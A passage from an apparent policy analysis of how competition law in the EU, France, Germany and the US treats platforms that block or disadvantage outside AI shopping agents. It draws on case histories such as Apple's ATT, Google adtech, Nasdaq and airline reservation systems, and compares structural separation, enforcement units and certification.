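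The Bundeskartellamt's president, Andreas Mundt, similarly accepted that Apple may protect users more than the law requires, as long as it doesn't treat its own services better than its competitors'. The authority also said it was not trying to get more people to accept personalised advertising.

Apple also had a financial interest in the rule. It often takes a commission when users pay for an app, but generally gets no share of the advertising revenue of other companies' apps. A rule that makes advertising less profitable could push publishers towards charging users. A four-year study by Reinhold Kesler, which PPC Land summarises, found that ATT raised the likelihood that an app charged an upfront price by only 0.071 percentage points compared with apps in Google's store. This doesn't cover every way Apple might benefit, but it suggests that Apple's incentive was larger than its actual gain.

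Suppose a dominant marketplace made shoppers who used an outside agent click past a warning and enter a code from their phone for each purchase, while its own assistant could buy a kettle with one tap. The marketplace would have a good reason to guard against fraud, and it could defend the difference fairly easily if its records showed that outside agents were involved in ten times as much fraud. The defence would be much weaker if a single approval at setup would stop nearly as much fraud. The marketplace would also need evidence to justify an alarming warning.

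Apple's rules were unusually easy to compare, because anyone with an iPhone could see the pop-ups, while a platform's bot detector is hidden.

Apple appealed the French decision to the Paris Court of Appeal (Comte and Hirst, 2025, *Apple appeals French watchdog's app tracking transparency decision*). In April 2026 the court refused to exclude the advertising associations that had complained, but it had not yet ruled on the substance (*Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*). Apple also said it would appeal in Italy (TechCentral.ie, 2025, *Italy fines Apple nearly €100m over app privacy feature*). These cases show how regulators reason, but higher courts may still disagree.

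Despite the fine, a Paris judge declined in January 2026 to suspend ATT and questioned whether it was unlawful, according to *Apple ATT* (2026), a statement by four French advertising and publishing associations (Alliance Digitale, GESTE, SRI and UDECAM).

The German compromise has critics on both sides. The associations that complained consider the commitments too weak for what the authority found, according to *Apple must amend ATTF rules found to be in breach of antitrust* (2026), a press release from ZAW, the German advertising industry's association. Reuter (2026), in *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design*, objects that the authority has watered down a warning that protected people fairly well. Users have the best claim to be heard, and how they fare depends on whether publishers use their 4,000 characters to inform them or to wear them down.

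The commitments bind Apple only in Germany, but Apple says the changes will apply in almost all EU countries. Authorities in Romania and Poland have also examined ATT.

Section 19a of Germany's competition act also lets the Bundeskartellamt declare that a company is of paramount significance across markets and then forbid particular kinds of conduct, including self-preferencing, unless the company proves an objective justification. Germany's highest civil court confirmed Apple's status in March 2025, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *Proceedings against Apple*. The authority has given Amazon, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, the same status, so it could examine how Amazon treats outside agents without first proving that Amazon dominates a particular market.

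### The Digital Markets Act

Abuse cases take years, so the EU adopted the Digital Markets Act (DMA) in 2022 to impose duties in advance. The Act applies to "gatekeepers", very large companies that the Commission designates for particular services. The designated services include Amazon's marketplace, WhatsApp, Google Search, Android and Apple's iOS. The Commission doesn't have to prove dominance or harm in each case. It can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated violations. On July 8, 2026, the EU's General Court dismissed Apple's challenge to its designation.

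The legislators did not write the Act with AI agents in mind, so its duties fit them unevenly.

| Duty | Services it covers | What an outside agent could gain |
|---|---|---|
| No favouring of the gatekeeper's own products in ranking (Article 6(5)) | Designated services that rank products or services, such as search engines and marketplaces | Fairer placement in results, but no right to log in |
| Equal access to hardware and software features (Article 6(7)) | Operating systems and virtual assistants | The phone functions that the gatekeeper's own assistant uses, free of charge |
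| Access to a user's data, with the user's permission (Article 6(9)) | All designated services | Order history and similar data, but no right to place an order |
| Connections with other messaging services (Article 7) | Designated messaging services, such as WhatsApp | Probably little, because the duty concerns messages between people |

The ban on favouring one's own products could therefore apply if Rufus, Amazon's assistant, kept recommending Amazon's own kettles first. Its recommendations might count as a ranking, because the Act's definition includes results presented by new technical means. But blocking Muse isn't ranking it, and the duty to provide equal access to features doesn't extend to marketplaces. The Act gives a shopper's agent a stronger claim to see the shopper's order history than to check out on the shopper's behalf.

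Outside agents have much stronger rights on phones. On January 27, 2026, the Commission opened two proceedings to specify what Google must do under the Act. One concerned how Google should give competing AI services the same access to Android features as its own assistant, Gemini. The other concerned sharing Google's search data, including whether AI chatbot makers could qualify for it. The Commission gave itself six months to finish. Google objected that further rules could compromise privacy and security.

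An assistant needs deep access to a phone to be useful. It may have to start when the user speaks, see what is on the screen and act inside other apps. If only Google's Gemini can do these things, a competing assistant will look worse even if its AI model is better. But a malicious assistant with the same access could read private messages or spend money. The EU's Digital Markets Act allows a gatekeeper to take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of its system, if it justifies them. Google could therefore require competing assistants to pass a security review, but would have trouble defending a review that no competitor could pass.

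Apple has made the security objection most forcefully. In June 2024 it said it would not release its new AI features, including improvements to Siri, in the EU that year because the Act's interoperability duties might force it to weaken privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took this as an admission that Apple was limiting competition. Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones in spring 2025.

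The delay did not settle whether Apple was right about the risk. Siri can draw on data from many apps, so giving other assistants equal access would be a more serious step than opening iOS to other companies' watches and headphones, which the Commission ordered in March 2025. But a phone maker that cites security also has a financial interest in limiting competitors' access. Requiring Apple to justify each restriction is a sensible way to deal with both concerns, but it also gives Apple a reason to withhold features from European users until it knows what it must share.

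Competitors have limited influence over how the Commission resolves such questions. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability* criticises the Commission for preferring private agreements with gatekeepers and notes that the Act gives third parties little role in enforcement. Private talks can be faster than litigation, but the public learns less about why the Commission accepted a particular security argument. The German commitments on ATT are better for third parties because app publishers can complain directly to the trustee.

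The Commission has been reviewing the Act, and Slaughter and May's *Competition Law in the Digital Age* (2026) says the review could bring stricter requirements for AI and cloud services, even as the EU tries to simplify its other digital rules.

### The French authority's opinion on agents

France's competition authority addressed AI agents directly in Opinion 26-A-05, adopted on July 17, 2026. It had begun the inquiry on its own initiative in January, received around 40 responses to a public consultation and heard from companies including Google, OpenAI and the French online retailer Cdiscount. The opinion doesn't bind any company.

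OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accounted for more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*. Two of the three had grown without a large existing platform, which suggests that companies can succeed without one. But the authority found that companies without a platform face much higher costs to reach users. It gave Microsoft's Copilot in Office 365, Gemini in Android and Meta AI in WhatsApp as examples of built-in advantages.

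Integrated companies also benefit from data that competitors can't reasonably copy, including records of how people use their services. Some own search engines that can find and rank information for their agents. Besides the risk of self-preferencing, the authority warned that these companies could lock users in through contracts or technical barriers, or later change their agents' prices in ways that drive out competitors.

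The opinion also gives online shops some support. Agents sent e-commerce sites in France less than 5% of their traffic, but the authority thought this could reach 20% to 25% by 2030. Shops could then depend on agents that choose which products people see, and would lose information about their customers' behaviour. An agent's maker could favour its own products or those of companies that pay it. A marketplace that fears this has a commercial reason to restrict outside agents beyond protecting its own assistant.

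The authority made six recommendations, set out in full in the Autorité de la concurrence's *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026):

1. Governments should enforce existing law fully before writing more. If new measures prove necessary, they should start with guidelines or talks modelled on the DMA's specification proceedings, and any new legislation should come from the EU.
2. Competition authorities should watch large companies' investments in AI developers, whether users can really choose an outside agent over a built-in one, and how agents select and rank services.
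3. Authorities should protect fair access to the channels that distribute agents. The Commission should consider bringing online marketplaces for AI models under the DMA.
4. Regulators should help users compare agents, and should run technical tests of them.
5. Integrated companies should let outside agents work with their services, with complete and up-to-date documentation, and users should be able to move their data from one agent to another.
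6. Standards for shopping agents should be as open as security and reliability allow, and no dominant company should control them.

The fifth recommendation is the most relevant to the kettle example, but it asks companies to cooperate voluntarily. A marketplace could publish excellent documentation for outside agents while its detector still blocked many of them. None of the six recommendations covers how platforms should detect agents, what error rates they should accept or how a blocked shopper could appeal. Authorities could address some of this under existing law, which is the approach the authority prefers, but they would first need a company's internal data.

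The case for relying on existing law is that technology moves faster than legislation, and the WhatsApp order restored access within months of Meta's ban. Italy's authority and the Commission could act that quickly partly because Meta had published the ban, and they would have had more trouble with a detector that gradually became stricter.

### The narrower American rules

US law has no general ban on self-preferencing. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main statute on monopolies, forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by excluding competitors, but a monopolist usually has no duty to help them. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court reasoned that forcing monopolists to share can discourage investment and make collusion between competitors easier, and that courts are poorly placed to set the price and terms of access. The history of Meta's WhatsApp fees supports the last point,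 since several authorities ordered access and then had to deal with the price.

The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth and refused to sell it lift tickets at the normal retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company, which seemed willing to lose sales to hurt its competitor. In *Trinko* the Court described that case as close to the outer limit of liability.

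The Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes Amazon's and Meta's headquarters, has read the exception narrowly. Under its 2020 decision in *FTC v. Qualcomm*, the exception applies only if a company ended a voluntary and profitable arrangement, its only conceivable reason was to sacrifice short-term profit to exclude competition, and it is refusing to supply something it already sells to similar customers.

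Perplexity and Meta would have trouble meeting this test against Amazon, because Amazon never agreed to admit their agents. The WhatsApp chatbots would do better on the first condition, because Meta had let them in before it shut them out. But they paid Meta almost nothing, so Meta could deny that the arrangement had been profitable and point to the cost of carrying their messages. The change of terms that led to an emergency order in Europe might therefore be lawful in the United States.

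In 2013 Facebook adopted a policy of refusing some API access to apps that copied its main features. The FTC challenged the policy in a 2020 lawsuit. Judge James Boasberg held in 2021 that a general policy of withholding access from competitors was lawful, even for a monopolist. He said that cutting off a particular app might have been unlawful, but that Facebook's cutoffs had happened too long ago to support the order the FTC wanted.

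American and EU courts also treat security arguments differently. When Epic Games challenged Apple's control over how iPhone users get apps, the Ninth Circuit accepted security and privacy in 2023 as legitimate reasons for Apple's restrictions. Epic then had to identify an alternative that would work virtually as well without costing much more, but failed. In an EU abuse case, Apple would have to prove that its restriction was proportionate. This difference may matter more for agents than any disagreement about the value of competition, because the platform holds the evidence about fraud. A US plaintiff can demand that evidence only if its claim survives until the stage when the parties exchange evidence.

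Pattison and colleagues conclude that American laws and terms of service give platforms practically unlimited discretion to block agents. They propose instead a presumption that people who may use a service may also send an authenticated agent to use it for them. This presumption would reverse the starting point of *Trinko*. It would help shoppers, but platforms would bear the cost of admitting agents unless lawmakers let them charge for it.

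Congress came closest to a general rule with the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which Senators Amy Klobuchar and Chuck Grassley introduced in 2021. The bill would have barred the largest platforms from favouring their own products in ways that materially harm competition. It would also have barred them from applying or enforcing their terms of service unequally among similar business users where that materially harmed competition. This second provision addressed biased policing more directly than anything in the DMA, although a shopper's agent might not have counted as a "business user".

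Platforms could have defended themselves by showing that a measure protected safety, privacy or security and was not a pretext. Opponents argued that this defence was too narrow and that the bill would make platforms hesitate to remove harmful apps and sellers. The objection has some force for agents, because a company that risked a lawsuit each time it blocked a competitor's agent might wait too long to stop a dangerous one. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 16 votes to 6 in January 2022, but the full Senate never voted on it. Klobuchar and Grassley introduced a new version in 2023, which also stalled.

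That leaves individual monopoly cases. The FTC and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023, alleging that it punishes sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere and, in effect, makes them buy its delivery services to qualify for Prime. Amazon says its practices keep prices low and deliveries reliable. In 2024 Judge John Chun let most of the case go ahead and later scheduled a trial for February 2027.

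The FTC accuses Amazon of skewing its search results towards its own products, but mainly as evidence of what a monopolist can get away with. The case isn't about shopping agents, but a victory for the FTC would still help the companies that make them. A finding that Amazon holds a monopoly would give those companies a starting point for their own claims, though they would still have to show that Amazon had a duty to deal with them, which the law defines narrowly. The FTC has also asked the court to consider structural relief, which could include breaking up parts of the company.

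## Separating the enforcer from the agent business

If the FTC wins its case against Amazon, the court could order Amazon to sell part of its business or to run it differently. A sale would create structural separation, which puts two activities under different owners so that neither has a reason to favour the other. Functional separation keeps both in one company but gives them separate staff, data, goals and reporting lines. A behavioural remedy, such as an order to treat rivals equally, leaves ownership unchanged. Such orders need supervision, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining divestiture*, while a sale changes what the company owns. Companies have acted as both referee and competitor in stock markets, airlines and online advertising, and authorities have dealt with the conflict differently in each.

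### The stock market that disciplined its own dealers

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) policed its own members, American brokers and dealers, under federal law and also ran Nasdaq, the country's second-largest stock market. Nasdaq dealers called market makers posted a price at which they would buy a share and a slightly higher price at which they would sell it. The difference, called the spread, was a cost to investors and income to the dealers.

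Prices at the time moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) reported that dealers hardly ever used odd eighths, such as $20 1/8 or $20 3/8, for 70 of 100 actively traded stocks, including Apple. That kept the spread on those stocks at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares of one of them and immediately sold them would lose at least $250. If dealers had used every eighth, the loss could have been as low as $125.

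Competition should have prevented NASDAQ dealers from avoiding odd-eighth quotes, since any dealer could have won business by offering a slightly better price. Christie and Schultz found that trading activity and other common explanations for wide spreads did not account for the pattern. Newspapers reported the finding on May 26 and 27, 1994. On May 27, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began using odd eighths far more often, and average spreads on those shares fell by nearly half (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994, *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-8th Quotes*). Apple's spreads fell one trading day later.

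*Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* attributes the pattern to preference trading rather than collusion. In preference trading, brokers send orders to a dealer they have chosen in advance, so a dealer who posts a better price may gain little from it. In that analysis, ordinary economic characteristics of the shares explain which ones lacked odd eighths. This could explain why spreads were wide, but it doesn't easily explain the overnight change, because the economics of trading Microsoft's shares were much the same on May 27 as two days earlier. The timing doesn't prove collusion either, since dealers might have dropped an innocent habit for fear of lawsuits.

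The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American stock markets, investigated for more than 18 months. Its staff reviewed thousands of hours of taped conversations and hundreds of thousands of pages of documents, according to an appendix to the SEC's 1996 report. They found that some dealers had harassed or refused to trade with others who offered narrower spreads. Some had also shared information about their customers' orders, backed away from prices they had posted, or reported trades late.

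The SEC also criticised the NASD. By 1990 the NASD knew of evidence of the pricing habit but did not investigate it properly. It was lax in enforcing rules requiring dealers to honour their posted prices and report trades on time. Meanwhile it put its enforcement effort into users of the Small Order Execution System, which filled small orders automatically at the dealers' prices. Some fast traders used that system to trade with dealers who had not yet updated their prices, which cost the dealers money. The NASD was therefore stricter with outsiders who reduced its members' income than with the members, as the threshold rule predicts for a shop and its rivals' agents. The NASD neither admitted nor denied the findings.

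By then, the NASD had asked a committee led by the former senator Warren Rudman to review its structure. In 1995 the committee recommended that the NASD separate regulation from running the market. The NASD set up two subsidiaries, NASD Regulation to do the policing and another to run Nasdaq. People from outside the industry took half the seats on each subsidiary's board and most of those on the parent's. The NASD also promised an extra $100 million for surveillance, enforcement and audits, most of it over the following five years.

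This functional separation weakened the dealers' control over discipline, but it probably did little to make trading cheaper. Spreads on several big shares had already halved after the newspaper reports, two years before the settlement. In 1997 new SEC rules made dealers display customers' orders that offered better prices than their own, so outsiders could compete with them. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) still found signs of anticompetitive practices after those rules. Their results were consistent with their prediction that dealers would use the avoided prices more often when they could quote anonymously, because nobody would know whom to punish.

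The split also created a new problem by putting the people who saw warning signs in a different subsidiary from the people who could act on them. In 2005 the SEC reported that Nasdaq employees had noticed suspicious trading by a member firm and had not told NASD Regulation, according to the financial newspaper Investment Executive. Nasdaq had paid NASD Regulation more than $138 million for 2002 and 2003 to act as its main regulator, so the regulator wasn't obviously short of money.

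The NASD later sold Nasdaq, and in 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA doesn't own a stock market, so it has no exchange to protect. But brokers and dealers still pay its fees and hold some of its board seats. The exchanges, which are now run for profit, remain legally responsible for policing their markets and pay FINRA to do part of that work. The SEC still supervises FINRA. This is arguably as important as the change of ownership, because it took an outside authority with the power to demand tapes to uncover the NASD's failures.

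### Airlines and the screens that ranked flights

In the 1970s United and American Airlines began installing terminals for their own reservation systems, Apollo and Sabre, in travel agencies. Travel agents used them to compare and book flights on many airlines, but the airline that owned the system decided the order in which the flights appeared. Travel agents made most bookings from the first screen, so a rival whose flights appeared on the third screen lost passengers. Robert Crandall, who ran American, told Congress that this preferential display was the competitive reason for building the system.

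In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the US airline regulator, barred airline-owned reservation systems from using an airline's identity to rank flights in their main display. It also required them to charge all participating airlines the same booking fee. The crudest bias was fairly easy to stop because anyone with a terminal could see it.

Airlines that owned reservation systems kept some less visible advantages. They could choose ranking criteria that looked neutral but suited their own timetables, for instance by giving more or less weight to a change of planes. An owner's flights often had a faster and more reliable connection to its system, so travel agents could be surer that a seat shown as free was free. Airlines also paid agencies bonuses for giving them a larger share of bookings, which gave the agencies a reason to ignore a neutral list. The booking fees were the same for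 every airline but well above the cost of processing a booking, and an owner paid them to itself, as Meta would if it charged its own assistant for WhatsApp messages.

The Department of Transportation, which inherited the rules, extended them in 1992 to cover some of these technical advantages. Competitors had less success in court, where the Ninth Circuit rejected their monopoly claims against American and United in 1991, partly because control of a reservation system didn't give either airline the power to eliminate competition in air travel.

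American's parent company spun off Sabre in 2000, and by 2003 the other US airlines had also sold their stakes in the main systems. The Department concluded that most of the rules were no longer needed, especially now that travellers could book online. Most lapsed in January 2004, and the ban on display bias followed in July.

The sale removed Sabre's reason to favour American but did not make Sabre neutral. In January 2011, Sabre moved American's flights down its displays during a dispute over American's efforts to reach travel agencies directly. An independent intermediary can still punish a company that tries to bypass it. A marketplace that sold its shopping assistant would be in much the same position, because it would still lose advertising income when agents skipped its sponsored listings.

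### Google on both sides of an auction

When someone opens a news page, an automated auction often decides which ad appears. The publisher offers the space through software called an ad server, advertisers bid through buying tools, and an exchange matches them. Google had a leading product at each stage: an ad server called DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP), the buying tools Google Ads and DV360, and an exchange called AdX. It therefore acted for the publisher and many of the advertisers while also running the auction.

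The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €2.95 billion over abusive practices in online advertising technology* (2025) describes how Google favored its own ad exchange, AdX. DFP, Google's ad server for publishers, told AdX in advance the value of the best competing bid. If another exchange bid $2.00 for a space, AdX could win it with $2.01. Google Ads also mostly avoided competing exchanges, so those exchanges missed out on much of the advertisers' money. Publishers could see what their space sold for, but had a much harder time seeing how Google had set up the auction.

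In April 2025, U.S. District Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in publisher ad servers and ad exchanges and had unlawfully tied the two together. She rejected the government's claim about tools for advertisers. The European Commission fined Google that September for largely similar conduct, but based its case on Google's dominance in ad servers and buying tools.

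American and European authorities took different positions on the remedy. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell AdX and eventually give up DFP, which an independent body would run as open-source software. Brinkema refused on September 2, 2026. In an opinion released two weeks later, she called a break-up "neither realistic nor needed," according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*.

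In *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*, Montoya (2026) sets out the judge's reasons for not ordering a sale. A sale would be complex and burdensome for Google, courts don't normally order one in tying cases, and the government had not lined up a buyer. The judge also thought data sharing and connections with competitors could achieve the same result, and worried that AI might transform the industry before a long break-up was finished.

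Montoya, who thinks the ruling changes very little, objects that potential buyers had testified but could hardly commit to a purchase before inspecting the business. That seems fair, but the stronger objection is that Google had repeatedly found new ways to favour itself when it dropped old ones, and had broken remedies that authorities in other countries imposed. The judge gave this evidence little weight, reasoning that courts don't order a sale to guarantee that a company will have no incentive to break the law again. The court set out to fix the conduct and accepted that the conflict of interest would remain.

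The conduct rules require Google to connect AdX and DFP to Prebid, open-source software that lets a publisher offer the same ad space to several exchanges. Google may not bring back "Last Look", its practice of seeing competing bids before making its own, and Google Ads may not favour Google's exchange when it bids for certain kinds of space on other companies' sites. Google also agreed to explain how its auctions work, according to the Department of Justice (2026), which presents the ruling as a victory. But DV360, the tool that large advertisers use, is exempt from the data-sharing orders.

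A monitor and a technical committee will check Google's compliance for six years, though the government wanted 15. The lawyer Fayrouze Masmi-Dazi thinks the committee and the possibility of extending the remedies could help make Google comply, according to Journal du Net's *Procès Google adtech* (2026). Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports that the Justice Department has left open the possibility of an appeal. American authorities have so far failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, so a forced sale of Amazon's or Meta's agent business looks unlikely for now.

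According to Wolters Kluwer's *Impact of the EC decision on Google's AdTech*, the European Commission said in 2023 that a behavioural remedy would probably fail because Google was active on both sides of the ad tech market and could find new ways to favour itself. In its 2025 decision, the Commission kept its preliminary view that only selling part of Google's services would solve the problem, but gave Google 60 days to propose another remedy. EU law permits a forced sale only when no behavioural remedy would be equally effective, or when an equally effective one would burden the company more than a sale.

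A year later the Commission had still not ordered a sale, according to Euractiv's *Un an après, l’UE bute à nouveau sur le démantèlement* (2026). Kirkwood (2026) explains in *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?* that the American ruling makes a sale harder, because it rests partly on the view that Google's products are too closely integrated to separate. Google strengthened this argument each time it integrated its products further. A platform that builds its agent deep into its service may later be able to make the same argument.

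### What followed an order for equal treatment

France tried a behavioural remedy on the same business several years earlier. To settle a case with the French competition authority in 2021, Google promised to share auction data equally with competing supply-side platforms, which sell publishers' advertising space. It had until June 30, 2022 to do so.

*Gatekeepers and Self-Preferencing*, by Decarolis and Li, examines the results by comparing major French websites with a synthetic control group, a weighted combination of other sites that approximates what would have happened without the change. After the deadline, the French publishers' revenue and the number of advertisers fell markedly relative to that group. The publishers, whom the order should have helped, seem to have lost money.

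Decarolis and Li argue that publishers choose the service that sells their ad space, but the choice also affects advertisers. They estimate that French advertisers got about ten times as much value from publishers that used Google's tools as from those that used competing ones. Equal access to data made the competing services more attractive to publishers, so some moved to services that advertisers were less willing to use. Google also had less reason to attract publishers once it expected to earn less from them.

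The preference for Google's tools may not simply reflect better quality. The European Commission found that Google's own buying software steered advertisers away from competing exchanges, which would have made those exchanges look less valuable. On that reading, the French order did badly because it corrected the bias on the publishers' side but not on the advertisers' side. The simulations also support this explanation, since an improvement of less than 1% in what competing tools were worth to advertisers, relative to Google's, would have offset the loss.

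Decarolis and Li also simulated a sale, which raised total welfare only if it narrowed the quality gap for advertisers by more than 5.49%. That figure is less precise than it looks because it depends on the structure of the model. The more reliable result is that neither a sale nor a behavioural order is always better. Their model also predicts severe long-run harm to publishers and advertisers if Google took over the whole market for selling services, so they don't conclude that authorities should leave self-preferencing alone.

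A similar mistake is possible with shopping agents. A shopper chooses the agent, but merchants have to handle its orders. If an authority made a marketplace admit every agent on equal terms, and some of those agents ordered the wrong size or disputed payments more often, merchants would bear the cost and might raise prices or leave. The authority would need to decide who pays for an agent's mistakes as well as which agents the marketplace must admit.

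### The argument for a clean break

Lina Khan made an influential case for structural separation in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), two years before she became chair of the FTC. She proposes barring dominant platforms from competing with the businesses that depend on them. American law has imposed similar separations before. A 1906 act stopped railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, since a railway could favour its own coal over a competitor's. A 1956 law limited which other businesses a company could run if it owned several banks.

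Part of the argument for separation is that an authority can check fairly easily whether a platform owns a competing business, but to enforce equal treatment it has to understand each ranking or detection system and keep up with every change. The airline rules support Khan on this point, because the regulator was still dealing with new forms of bias eight years after it banned the obvious one. The case for separation is even stronger for bot detection, because a detection system is harder to inspect than a list of flights.

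Critics reply that a ban would lose the benefits of integration. The law professor Herbert Hovenkamp argued in *Antitrust and Platform Monopoly* (2021) that changing who makes a platform's decisions could work better than dividing up its assets. How much value a ban would destroy depends on the agent. Rufus mainly helps people find things in Amazon's own store and would be worth much less to another owner. Muse shops on many websites, so a buyer could run it much as Meta does, though it would lose its place in people's Instagram messages.

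The agent business could also cause problems after it is sold. *New Gateway, Same Gatekeepers*, a 2026 report from the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank, warns that one or a few companies may come to control personal agents. In presenting the report, Colville worries that those companies could charge merchants excessive commissions, favour whoever pays them and use what they know about each shopper to set individual prices. Colville traces much of the danger to large companies' existing products. A list of services to which they can tie their assistants includes 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products.

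Separating an agent from those products would remove the advantage it gets from them, but the agent could still become powerful in other ways, since OpenAI and Anthropic grew without them. Colville expects an agent's maker to behave better if users can easily switch to another agent. An authority that ordered a sale would therefore also have to ensure that users could take their history and settings with them. Otherwise, the buyer could end up with the same hold over shoppers that the platform had.

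### What each form of separation would change for agents

An authority could make a platform sell its agent business, make it police bots through a separate unit, or hand some of the policing to a body run by the industry.

| Form of separation | Bias it removes | Bias it leaves | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of the agent business | The platform's wish to protect its own agent | The wish to block agents that skip its advertising or bypass it | Lost integration, and security data split between two companies |
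| Separate enforcement unit | Direct pressure from the managers who sell the agent | The influence of a common owner who sets goals and budgets | Duplicated staff, and warnings that don't cross the data wall |
| Industry-run regulator | One platform's control over the verdict | The influence of its largest members | Slower decisions, and rules that may keep newcomers out |

#### Selling the agent business

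Selling the assistant might remove only part of the shop's conflict of interest. In the threshold example, the outside agent cost the shop 2. Suppose 1.5 of that was lost advertising and 0.5 was lost business for the shop's own assistant. Selling the assistant would raise the value of the outside agent's session to the shop from 1 to 1.5, and the shop's threshold for blocking from 0.10 to 0.14. The shop would still block a session with a 0.20 chance of being harmful, which a neutral referee with a threshold of 0.25 would let in.

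If the proportions were reversed, with 0.5 in advertising and 1.5 for the assistant, the threshold would rise to 0.22 and the shop would admit that session. A sale therefore helps most where the platform earns little from the attention an agent diverts. It would help less at Amazon, which has a very large advertising business, than at a platform that restricts outside agents mainly to promote its own.

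The two businesses would also have to be independent of each other, unlike X and Grok. The buyer matters too, because the companies most able to afford a large agent business include other platforms. If Google bought Amazon's assistant, it would have one more agent to favour in Chrome.

A sale also splits the evidence of fraud between two companies. The shop sees stolen passwords, strange delivery addresses and failed payments. The agent's maker sees what the user asked for and whether a web page contained hidden instructions that tried to hijack the agent. An order for ten gift cards might look normal to either company alone but suspicious to someone with both records. The two companies could agree to share warnings, but each would have commercial reasons to hold some back, and a shopper might not want every purchase and conversation to pass between them.

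#### A separate enforcement unit

A company could give its unit for policing bots a separate budget and a head who reports to independent directors instead of the executive in charge of the agent. That would change little if the company also limited how much revenue the unit's decisions could cost, as Meta did with the team that vetted its advertisers.

The company's data wall would need to block access in both directions. Staff who build the platform's agent should not see logs of competing agents' sessions, which show what those agents' customers buy and how the agents work. Enforcement staff should not see how much money each agent brings in or costs the company. They would then judge a session by what the agent does in it, just as the detector in the threshold example scored sessions before anyone chose the cut-off.

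Hiding revenue from the enforcement unit can instead make it block too many sessions. If managers judge the unit only by how much fraud gets through, harmless sessions have no value to it, so its best threshold falls to zero and it would gain by blocking nearly everyone. The unit needs a positive value for each harmless session that doesn't depend on which agent runs it. In the example, a value of 3 would restore the neutral threshold of 0.25. But in most companies management would choose that value, and management also profits from the agent.

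The Nasdaq case suggests a second weakness, since a report of suspicious trading could go missing there even if the wall didn't forbid reporting it. A platform could require its agent team to report every suspected attack to the enforcement unit, and allow the unit to send warnings back. Some records are hard to classify, though. A log of a competitor's agent trying forty passwords in a minute is evidence of an attack, but it may also reveal how the competitor's product handles logins. The unit could describe the attack to the agent team without naming the agent, which would protect most of the commercial information and still help the team defend against the attack.

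Functional separation would probably cost a large platform much less than a sale, because it keeps the assistant and the shop connected. A small shop couldn't sensibly run two teams. Functional separation depends heavily on the company's good faith, since the same management can move people between units, cut a budget or decide that a commercial problem is a security one. The NASD's version had outsiders on its boards and SEC oversight, but a private platform would have neither unless a regulator or a court required them.

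#### An industry-run regulator

Platforms and agent makers could jointly fund a body that set rules for detecting agents, heard appeals and punished members that broke its rules. In its 1996 report, the SEC listed the usual advantages of self-regulation, including expert knowledge, less need for a large government bureaucracy and the ability to set ethical standards above the legal minimum. A joint body for agents could also combine warnings from many sites to notice a thief who tries one stolen password at each of fifty shops.

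The NASD is also the best warning against the idea, because its most powerful members influenced whom it disciplined despite its expertise. The SEC found that dealers also had too much influence over how it applied its membership criteria. In an equivalent body for agents, large platforms and established agent makers could agree on security requirements that were reasonable for them but too expensive for a startup. Board seats for users and smaller companies would help, but these outsiders would need information from the members to challenge them.

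Most American brokers who deal with the public are legally required to join FINRA, and the SEC reviews its rules and disciplinary decisions. Amazon could leave a voluntary body as soon as a decision went against it, so the body would mostly bind companies that already behaved well. The body would also have to leave urgent decisions to the platforms, since a shop under attack can't wait for a committee to meet.

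A platform can change its structure in stages. The NASD put regulation into a subsidiary in 1996, sold Nasdaq over the following decade and joined a wider regulator in 2007. Because selling an agent business is hard to reverse, an authority could first require a separate enforcement unit, then order a sale if that unit failed.

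## Outside checks that stop short of separation

An authority can also limit what the company may decide by itself without changing the platform's structure. An outside body can certify agents, agents can prove their identity, auditors can test the detector, and people can appeal blocks and bans. Each check shifts some discretion from the platform to somebody else, who may also have a stake in the outcome.

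### Certification

Zhang and Xu compare three ways to decide whether a shopper may use an agent. The shop decides under platform control, and the shopper decides under user control. Under certified delegation, it depends on whether the agent meets a published standard.

The proposed right is narrow. The shopper remains the account holder and can withdraw the agent's authority at any time, and the agent may do only what the shopper could already do by hand. The right does not permit scraping a site, defeating a CAPTCHA or getting around a security system.

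The model has three parties: a user (the shopper), an agent's maker and a platform (the shop). Each invests before knowing how the gains will be shared. The shopper learns to set up and supervise the agent, the maker adapts it to the shop, and the shop improves its servers and fraud checks. The model then divides the gains by Shapley value, a standard formula that pays each party its average contribution across every order in which the three could have joined.

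Under platform control, the shop can wait until the maker has spent a year adapting its agent, then threaten to shut the agent out unless the maker gives up most of the gains. Economists call this hold-up. If the maker expects hold-up, it will invest less from the start, including in safety.

User control weakens that threat, but the maker still has too little reason to prevent harm to third parties, such as the friend whose address is in the shopper's account. Zhang and Xu call this a safety externality, meaning harm to people who had no part in the decision.

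Certified delegation switches between the two regimes. In the model, the agent's risk K falls as its maker invests more (i):

K = 0.15 / (1 + 2 × i)

An agent whose risk is at or below the threshold is protected by user control, and the shop can't refuse it merely because it is software. An agent above the threshold stays under platform control. Protected access gives the maker a reason to invest in meeting the standard.

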